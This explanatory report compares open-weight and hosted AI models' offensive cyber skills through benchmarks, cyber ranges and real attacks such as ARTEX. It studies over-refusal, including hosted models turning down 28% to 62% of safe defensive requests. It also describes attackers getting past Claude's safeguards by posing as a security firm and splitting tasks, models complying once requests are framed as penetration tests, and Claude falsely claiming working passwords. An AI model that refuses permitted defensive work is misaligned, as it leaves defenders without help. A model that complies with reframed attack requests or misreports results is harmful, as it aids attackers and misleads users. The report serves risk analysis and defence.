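ExploitGym, a larger test from the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, has 898 known flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. A model must use each flaw to run code that the system should forbid. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI reports 105 successes for GLM-5.3 under the same time limit. If Z.AI counted successes the same way, GLM-5.3 had about two-thirds as many as Mythos Preview four months after Anthropic announced that model.

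GLM-5.3 was also the first open-weight model that Irregular saw do well in its attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, it took control of an application, used it to reach internal services, worked across several machines and wrote its own tools to extract the target data. It also repaired scripts that failed, showing a persistence that GLM-5.2 had lacked.

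Irregular saw hosted models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about eight months before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. This lag is longer than the exploit tests suggest. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Succeeding "at least once" is also weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed.

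### Why finding flaws and exploiting them give different lags

The eight models in Z.AI's comparison all score between 77.2% and 84.5% on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 scores highest, so by that test the lag has disappeared. Scores on ExploitBench vary more, from 24.4% to 78.0% among the seven models that have them, and GLM-5.3 is third at 54.4%.

CyberGym no longer separates strong models well because most of them can complete most of its tasks. It also requires less than ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they compared could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards exploiting them inside the sandbox. Escaping the sandbox was the next large obstacle, and in May 2026 Mythos Preview was the only model they tested that could do it reliably.

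To turn a crash in the image library into a working exploit, an attacker has to control what the faulty code writes and where it writes it, get around the protections that modern systems add, and then make the program run the attacker's code. Suppose there are four such steps and a failure at any one ruins the exploit. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 41% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 81%. This compounding of small differences in reliability helps to explain why open-weight models trail further on cyber ranges than on short tasks.

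Memorised code may also make some models look better at finding flaws than they are. Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it spot the changes. Irregular saw hosted models do this too, so it doesn't explain why open-weight models trail them. But high scores on familiar software may not carry over to software a model has never seen. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and Japan's institute warns that a model may have read about them in training. Memory probably helps less there, because the model still has to produce code that works when the test runs it.

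The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a different cause. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, those answers would have contained few exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. Kimi K3 could then have learned to program well without learning to build exploits. This would explain why it did so much better on ordinary tests, but the evidence is indirect. Even if the explanation is correct, the effect didn't last long. Z.AI's later training for GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. Hosted safeguards may have delayed open-weight models' exploit-building by making their developers develop the skill themselves, which Z.AI and Moonshot have since done.

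For an N-day, the skill that matters is building exploits, because the patch already shows where the flaw is. Finding flaws matters more for zero-days, and open-weight models have a smaller known lag in that skill, but the tests of it are worse.

### Whether the gap is closing

In its newest estimate, published on 8 December 2026, AISI reported that the gap between open-weight and hosted models had "broadly held" since July. The estimate includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which represented the best hosted models of June, so it trailed hosted models by four to five months.

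Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, a small simulated company network, in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version of the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the results support calling the models comparable but don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. AISI used Kimi K3.1 Pro without modifying it, and each successful attack with it cost about $42.

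Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and did not deliberately include a route for the attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both hosted models solved it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 and typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

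AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary users of GPT-6.2 Astra could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could break into a well-run company in 15 hours. They matter less for comparing hosted and open-weight models, because AISI's other ranges have no defenders either. A head start might have helped Kimi K3.1 Pro too, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the error evidently didn't make the range easy.

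Measured in months, the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and has since stayed about the same. The gap in skill may be widening, because the same lag in months means a larger difference in skill when the leading models improve faster. The midpoints of AISI's two estimates of the lag are eight months and five and a half. If hosted models had meanwhile begun improving more than about 45% faster, the difference in skill would have grown even though the lag had shrunk. Results on the Zero Energy range suggest that the skill gap is widening, since the best hosted models always complete it and the best open-weight model hasn't completed it once. But a single range can exaggerate a difference, because a model that is only slightly too weak for one essential step fails every time.

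CAISI's method avoids part of this problem. It combines results from many tests into one scale, on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that gained 400 points would go from solving a type of task half the time to solving it about 91% of the time. A gap in points measures how much better the leading model is, and a gap in months indicates how long its advantage might last. But CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 on this scale was unusually uncertain because it came from only one test, ExploitBench.

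Forecasts that assume a stable lag have been fairly accurate so far. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived at about the early end of that range. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best hosted ones in 2027. A lag of 4 to 7 months from GPT-6 Astra's release in September would put that between January and April.

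The lag also depends on the starting date. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its cyber skills, so the lag is shorter if counted from the model's release than from when OpenAI first had it. Both dates may matter little to a criminal, because anyone who couldn't pass Anthropic's vetting had no authorised access to a model at the level of Mythos 5 with its safeguards lifted until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

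### Why a standard test understates a modified model

Testers usually take the model as its developer published it, connect it to a fixed set of tools and limit the length of each attempt. Someone modifying the model can change all of this. Open weights are unusual in also letting that person train the model further for one purpose, such as building exploits, and keep whatever works.

Even the way a model is connected to its tools can greatly change its score. When Japan's institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. On 32 of the 41 tasks, it had never called the program that does the scoring. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how the test set-up handled the model's reasoning from earlier messages, and the score rose to 8.34 with the same weights. A tester who stopped after the first run would have wrongly dismissed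 as harmless a model that an attacker would have kept adjusting the set-up to use.

The set-up also affected the early ExploitBench results for hosted models. Apart from Mythos Preview, only one model on the public scoreboard achieved arbitrary code execution. It did so on two flaws, using a proprietary system of tools and instructions around the model. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so it would probably have got further with a higher limit, which an attacker with enough money can set.

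According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's institute concludes that nobody should assume an open-weight model lacks an ability just because a test didn't find it. That rule is sensible, but if it were applied without limit, every published model would count as dangerous. Before publication, a developer can measure how much further training and better tools would add to a model's abilities.

Further training on security data might improve Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill only a little, since Moonshot's filtering had reduced it so little. Such training could improve a weaker model, such as Kimi K3, far more, as Moonshot's own later training showed.

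### Worst-case testing before release

OpenAI made the first full public measurement of this kind in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as a well-resourced modifier would, trying to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, they used reinforcement learning to train it to solve capture-the-flag challenges with the kind of coding tools an attacker would have. They then compared the resulting model with hosted models and other open-weight models.

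The specially trained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High risk level in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

A later outside test by CAISI is consistent with the unmodified gpt-oss having moderate skill. The model scored 42.2% on CVE-Bench and 49.5% on Cybench, two sets of short cyber tasks. GPT-5, the hosted model that OpenAI released in the same month as gpt-oss, scored 65.6% and 73.5%.

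This method directly addresses the weakness of standard tests, because it measures what the model could do after someone else modifies it. But OpenAI did the training, chose the comparison models and had an interest in the outcome. Capture-the-flag challenges are also mostly short, so training on them may not teach a model to sustain an attack across a network, the task on which open-weight models have trailed most. The result also becomes outdated, because someone modifying the model in late 2026 can use better training methods and tools than OpenAI had in mid-2025.

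No developer of a leading open-weight model seems to have published a full repeat since. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data comes closest, but Moonshot made it to measure the effect of its filtering, and ordinary later training with security data is milder than an all-out attempt to build the most dangerous version. Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 and its controls with selected partners for two weeks. Anthropic changed GLM-5.3's weights to remove refusals, not to add skill, and did so only after Z.AI had published them, when a bad result could no longer stop the release.

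A full repeat would be more informative today than it was for gpt-oss. In 2025, the worst-case version of gpt-oss was still weaker than hosted models that OpenAI considered acceptable for the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, even as released, matches a model that Anthropic would give only to vetted users. If further training made it more capable, it could exceed anything an unvetted attacker can otherwise get. Only a model's developer can find this out while it can still choose not to publish the weights.

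### The hardware a private user needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. Irregular gives the size of GLM-5.2 as 750 billion parameters, which take up 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Compressing them to half a byte each brings this down to 375 gigabytes but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A good graphics card in a home computer has 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory, and many of the processors used in data centres have 80 or more. A private user would need about ten 80-gigabyte processors for the full version or five for the compressed one, plus some memory for the text the model is working on.

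*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a much lower figure of 320 billion parameters for GLM-5.3, which is hard to reconcile with GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 sharing a base model. The conclusion for home users is the same, since 320 billion parameters at half a byte each still take 160 gigabytes.

Smaller models are easier to run. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, which take up roughly 60 gigabytes at half a byte each, and it fits on one data-centre processor. The 6.9-billion-parameter models from the biology filtering experiment would fit on an ordinary graphics card. But the models that did best on exploits and ranges are all large, so a person limited to a home computer can run only much less skilled ones.

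Some workstations have enough ordinary memory for a compressed copy of a large model, but they run it slowly. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 used an average of 11.3 million tokens before it reached the lowest tier of a task. A machine that handled 100 tokens a second, counting both what the model reads and what it writes, would take about 31 hours to use that many. A full range run of 100 million tokens would take more than 11 days. That speed might be acceptable for building one exploit in private, but it would be far too slow for attacking a network whose defenders could notice at any time.

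Renting computing power is cheaper for most people than buying computers. The whole Japanese test of GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 at a hosting service's prices, or about $17 per task, and took 74 hours of running time. A criminal who wants to hide requests from the hosting company can rent computers directly and run a copy of the model on them, but this costs more and leaves a billing record. Japan's institute also cites reports of attackers who avoided paying by installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers.

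## What is known about attackers' use of modified models

Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges, and anyone can download and modify it. Test results can't show whether criminals do so. Suppose an attacker uses a language model to break into the hospital in the invented example. If the model is Claude or ChatGPT, the company that runs it has a record of the requests and may notice the attack, close the account and publish a report. If it is a modified model on a private machine, the only record is on that machine, and the attacker can delete it.

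### What investigators can observe

When attackers run a language model themselves, their victims' logs still record the attack, but defenders can rarely tell from those logs which model the attackers used or whether anyone had modified it. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin therefore understates what defenders can see when he argues in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that attackers who run GLM-5.2 themselves have "zero visibility to any provider or defender".

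| Evidence | Who has it | Does it identify the model? | Does it reveal removed safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a hosted model | The operator | Yes | Doesn't apply, because outsiders can't remove them |
| Traffic on the victim's network | The victim | Rarely | No |
| An attacker's server that someone seizes or finds exposed | Police or researchers | Often, from its settings | Only if it holds the weights or names an altered version |
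| Prompts left behind in malware | Whoever analyses the malware | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Talk on criminal forums | Anyone with access | Only the models people discuss | Only as unverified claims |

A count of known cases is weak evidence of which models attackers prefer. Suppose 1,000 attackers use language models, 400 through hosted services and 600 with open-weight models. The hosted operators catch 30% of their 400 and publish all 120 cases. Investigators identify the model in 2% of the other 600 cases, which adds 12. Hosted models then account for 91% of the published cases, although 60% of the attackers used open-weight models.

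An investigator can also make the opposite error, by finding no trace of a hosted model and assuming that the attacker used an open-weight one, when the attacker may have used no model at all. Fraud statistics can be misread in a similar way. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI confirmed the use of AI in US$632 million of the US$8.6 billion that victims lost to investment scams, or about 7%. Much of the remaining 93% could be fraud without AI, although iTnews infers that most victims failed to recognise the AI. Some victims probably did miss it, and the FBI warns that its figures may be too low.

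### Hosted models misused despite their safeguards

The most detailed public case involves a hosted model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic based its account on its own records of the group's activity. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, lists major US companies and critical infrastructure among the targets. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a legitimate security firm and splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing exploits and sorting stolen data, while people approved the main decisions.

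Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic closed the accounts but published few technical details that outsiders could use to check who was responsible.

These attackers chose a hosted model with its safeguards on, even though they had state backing. They probably chose it for its quality, because open-weight models were further behind hosted ones in 2025 than they are now. FDD also cites warnings from OpenAI and Microsoft that states were using AI to automate hacking tasks, and a warning from Ukraine's cybersecurity agency that Russia was using AI to direct some attacks.

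In July 2026, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use hosted models such as Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models took a lot of expertise and computing power. His view is informed by hacker forums, where people compare models and trade jailbreaks, so it may not reflect attackers who stay off the forums.

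Many cases can't be assigned to any kind of model from what investigators have published. Axios describes three from the summer of 2026:

- The cloud security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack, which it called JadePuffer, in which one person used AI agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. An agent rewrote a piece of exploit code in 31 seconds.
- Sygnia, another security company, reported that a lone hacker had used AI to finish in 72 hours a cloud attack that would normally take weeks.
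- Researchers at Elastic found AI-generated malware in a fraud scheme against financial organisations in Mexico.

Axios doesn't name a model in any of the three cases. Walton also doubts parts of the JadePuffer case. The attacker's bitcoin address may have been made up by a model, which would have left the attacker no way to collect a ransom. The attack also didn't encrypt the data in a way that would have let the victim recover it.

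### Resold and stolen access

Some attackers reach hosted models through resellers, who open accounts under false identities or obtain stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a hosted model at the account holder's expense. The resellers then pass their customers' requests on to the model. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named "illegal API resellers" and open models as the two cheap sources of AI behind recent attacks, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

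Resale leaves the safeguards in place, because requests still pass through the operator's computers, but it weakens measures that depend on knowing the user. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in an account's history, and a reseller's account mixes the requests of many people. If the operator closes the account, the reseller can open another and keep serving the same customers. If the reseller is using a stolen key, closing the account hurts the company that owns it. Resale also distorts the operator's count of attackers, since one banned account may represent one attacker or 50.

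Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon told Axios that underground markets also sell jailbroken versions of leading models and models advertised as home-made. These advertisements are poor evidence that attackers use modified models, because a buyer usually can't tell whether the seller runs altered weights or adds a jailbreak to requests and forwards them to an ordinary hosted service.

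Open weights let attackers do without these sellers. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at Halcyon, said in June that criminals could run GLM-5.2 themselves and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security had more direct evidence of interest, from Russian-language forums where hackers discussed how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so these hackers were discussing the model as Z.AI had published it.

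### Open-weight models in real attacks

The clearest official evidence about which models attackers use comes from the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November. ARTEX is software that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it work through an attack with little supervision. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn that goal into commands and run them. The developer released ARTEX publicly in the summer of 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing.

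The FBI says attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states use ARTEX.

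ARTEX uses models from outside providers, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and has none of its own. The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common on the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributes this to the models' capability, low price and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

An attacker doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards if the model doesn't refuse when told the job is a penetration test. The FBI's explanation fits CAISI's finding that unmodified GLM-5.2 never refused an exploit task. Since ARTEX relies on outside providers, many of the requests probably passed through a company that could have screened them. For this group of attackers, weak safeguards at the provider seem to have mattered more than modified weights.

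The sample may be unrepresentative, though. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and the FBI thinks the number of installations is much higher. Exposed installations are the easiest to examine, and some may belong to legitimate testers. A careful group running a modified model behind a firewall would not appear in the sample.

Evidence from the security company CrowdStrike is consistent with the FBI's. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that the company is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. Many of them use DeepSeek models that Loui described as older, with safeguards that "are easy to overcome". If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again.

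Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how to look or what to look for. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a mistake that lets an outsider send commands to a database through a website. Programmers have known how to prevent this type of flaw for more than two decades. Johnson's account doesn't name the model.

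Investigators have not shown that any of these cases involved a model with its safeguards removed. Attackers may have used modified models undetected, or may seldom have needed them. Both are probably true to some extent, since modified models are easy to find on public platforms and many unmodified models already comply with attackers' requests.

Even official details can change. The FBI's original alert linked ARTEX to a compromise of a cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer systems. The text published six days later in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins". Some attempts may have failed, so the number of victims could be much smaller.

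ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition continued to circulate, as copies of a model's weights do after its developer stops offering them.

### The autumn 2026 figures

On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches software makers had issued over the summer. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

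The NCSC is well placed to know about attacks because organisations report incidents to it. It attributes the rise in AI-driven attacks to frameworks such as ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or resold access. But the accounts of its findings by Johnson and by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, do not give the number of incidents or the share involving each source of AI. They also do not mention modified weights.

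Japan has published numbers. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the counts of data breaches through unauthorised access that businesses reported to Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission. Dividing them by the number of days makes the periods comparable:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
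| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times the September rate. The true total is probably higher, because the count excludes financial and telecommunications firms.

The evidence linking the increase to AI is much weaker than the evidence for the increase itself. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools". A few weeks earlier, News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* had reported only concerns about the possible use of Chinese-developed AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, doesn't mention AI. The commission counts breaches, and a business that reports one may not know what software the intruder used.

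One break-in can also produce many reports. If an attacker gets into a company that stores customer records for 40 shops, all 40 may have to report a breach. Nippon.com's headline of 6 December, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests that this contributed to the rise in reports. The number of reports could therefore have grown faster than the number of attacks.

The FBI widened its warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks, and says campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors date back to at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named neither the agencies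 attacked nor the attackers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency separately reported responding to "numerous" attacks using automated AI tools, but gave no count.

The FBI's list of warning signs shows how little a victim can learn about the attacker's model. The list includes 102 internet addresses, sudden bursts of traffic, failed requests that the attacker quickly changes, and several new accounts within seconds (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). These signs can distinguish an automated agent from a person at a keyboard, but a modified DeepSeek model would produce much the same traffic as an unmodified one.

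There is good evidence that automated attacks rose and fairly good evidence that cheap open-weight models contributed, but the share of attacks that involved modified models is unknown. The timing of the rise doesn't reveal it either, because Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, shortly before the rise began, and ARTEX was spreading in the same weeks. Since Loui says many attackers use older models, the ARTEX framework was probably more important than the GLM-5.3 release.

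A series of large outages hit US services in mid-November, just as the FBI published its first alert, but they may have had nothing to do with attackers. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking them to ARTEX.

### What the same attackers would have used otherwise

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, one has to compare the harm done with the model to the harm the same people would have done with their next best option. Suppose a criminal group makes 100 attempts to break into company networks, with these results:

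| What the group uses | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|
| Conventional hacking tools | 4 |
| Resold access to a hosted model | 9 |
| An unmodified open-weight model | 10 |
| The same model with its safeguards removed | 11 |

Investigators who found the modified model on the group's server might overestimate its effect by attributing all 11 break-ins to it. Removing the safeguards added only one, because the group would have achieved ten with the original model. Publishing the weights added two, because the group would otherwise have bought resold access and achieved nine. Language models of every kind added seven, because the group would have achieved four without them. If the original model's refusals had limited the group to five break-ins, removing the safeguards would have added six.

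The autumn attacks seem closer to the case in which removal adds little. The NCSC points out that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited was new, and that their AI agents' tools "provide no new capability". It believes good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. But it says the frameworks do help attackers, because they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

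An attacker can do much more harm without any new capability. If automation cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, the group in the example can make 1,000 attempts for the price of 100. Even at the 4% success rate of conventional tools, it would break into 40 networks instead of four. More attempts also create more activity for defenders to notice. The NCSC considers the current frameworks easy to detect but warns that future ones may be stealthier.

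The baseline for judging a new model's risk also rises as other models are released. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, used Kimi 2.5 as its evidence when it judged open-weight models "extremely useful" for organising attacks. That model is several releases older than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once such a model is public, each successor adds less risk than it would have without the earlier release. Moonshot used this reasoning when it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison is fair for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the others' latest, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing.

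### Novices and skilled groups

AI tools can give novice attackers skills they lack. The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, and the attacker in Argentina gave instructions that a beginner could have written. Crystal Morin of Sysdig thinks someone with no ransomware skills might be able to repeat the JadePuffer attack. Before these tools existed, a novice's main options were to buy a simple ready-made tool or pay a more skilled criminal.

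This gain has limits. Baker said in June that much of the AI-generated malware in circulation was not very good and attackers' skill with the models had not caught up with their ambitions. Other researchers told Axios about exposed servers and prompts left behind in malware. ARTEX has since automated some of the work that novices found hardest, so these remarks may already be too reassuring.

Novices are also the least able to run a large modified model themselves. Most would need a host, a reseller or someone else's altered copy. Removing safeguards could still matter for novices, because they are more likely to ask outright for something harmful, and altering GLM-5.3 had its largest effect on requests of that kind.

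A skilled group already knows how to attack a network, so a model mainly saves it time and lets it attack more targets. The group can also have the model write new malware for every victim. Analysts told Johnson that they see this more often, and that it makes attacks harder to trace to a particular group, because they used to recognise attackers by their reused tools.

Skilled groups also gain secrecy from open weights. The spies who used Claude in 2025 lost their accounts and left Anthropic a record of their methods. If they had used a private copy of an open-weight model, no provider could have cut off their access or recorded what they did. Removing the model's refusals adds little for such groups, because an unmodified copy offers the same secrecy and experts can usually phrase a request so that the model complies.

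Attackers could gain more by training a model further to make it better at attacking. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the NCSC forecast that until 2027 only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own offensive models, and that other groups would use off-the-shelf ones. Starting from a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro is much cheaper than training one from scratch, so more groups may manage it than the agency expected. A group that did so would have good reason to keep the model private, and outsiders might first learn of it by finding it on a seized server.

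Most known cases involve stolen data or money. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) treats a major terrorist attack using AI, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible danger that has not yet occurred.

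## What safeguards cost defenders, and what open weights give them

The attackers in the FBI's and CrowdStrike's reports got plenty of help from unmodified models with weak safeguards, and a defender who relies on a hosted model with strong safeguards may get less help. Suppose attackers have broken into the hospital through its scanner. To find out what they did, someone on the IT staff copies their commands from a server log into a hosted model and asks it to explain them. The classifier then has to classify a request that consists mostly of the attackers' own commands.

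### Why defensive work resembles an attack

Testing for a flaw starts with the same steps as exploiting it, and other defensive work can look just as suspicious. An analyst taking malware apart asks how it hides, spreads and steals data, and so would someone planning to write a better version. A person responding to a break-in handles working exploit code and stolen passwords.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common web vulnerabilities. The request could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in. They rate its contribution to an attack as minimal, because an attacker would still have most of the work to do. The contribution becomes meaningful if the user also asks for an exploit, and nearly complete if the model must then find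 targets and run the exploit against them.

They recommend that developers ignore the user's stated purpose, since anyone can make one up. Developers should instead weigh how much a request would contribute to an attack, and how much harm the attack could do, against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. They should also consider how much expertise the answer would supply. By this standard, a model should explain the hospital's log, because explaining a past attack does little to advance a new one. Anthropic classes reading logs and analysing malware as benign in its categories for Fable 5, so blocking this request would be a mistake under the company's rules too.

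Current models don't always respond to requests consistently. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search cloud storage for passwords and then delete the audit logs. All three refused one version of the request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,390 real prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender with permission to do the work. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

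| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a break-in harder) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, and 11.6% from those who didn't. When the researchers removed the statements of authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, which often include them.

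All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. Saebo and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For each of 430 flaws, they asked for an analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit. They counted all 430 analysis requests as safe, along with requests for 157 proofs of concept that their experts thought would give an attacker little help. This made 587 of the 1,290 requests safe.

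Five of the seven hosted models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The open-weight models rarely refused anything. GLM-5.3 answered all 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten.

The range in the hosted models' refusal rates reflects both errors and a disagreement about what is safe, and a defender loses the help in either case. GPT-6 Astra, at the 28% end, refused every proof of concept but only five of the 430 analyses, almost as if it followed a simple rule against proofs of concept. Opus 5.5, at the other end, must have refused about 209 of the analyses as well. The analyses required the model to find and explain a flaw in the code, which Anthropic has deliberately restricted in some of its models.

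Opus 4.8's refusals also came late, after an average of about 247,000 tokens, so a user could wait through much of an investigation and never get the rest. GPT-6 Astra refused almost immediately in 863 of 865 cases, which at least lets a defender switch to another tool sooner.

Filters and automatic handovers outside the model accounted for 99.5% of the hosted models' refusals. That might suggest that a defender needs only an account with the filters off, but an OpenAI test shows that this isn't always enough. The company measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting past a login check:

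| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's screening for vetted users, but this made almost no difference in OpenAI's test. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the model's training still leads it to refuse some requests, such as penetration tests on live systems. In Saebo and colleagues' test, the filter probably stopped many requests before the model could refuse them. OpenAI chose especially sensitive tasks for its test, so Blue may help much more with everyday work.

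Explaining a request still seems to be a poor substitute for vetting. Saebo and colleagues repeated 50 tasks with introductions in which the user claimed to be a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester or a researcher testing models. Three of the five models hardly changed their behaviour. Opus 5.5 answered 53.4% of the safe requests without an introduction, but only 37.0% to 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests, so the same introductions would have helped an attacker.

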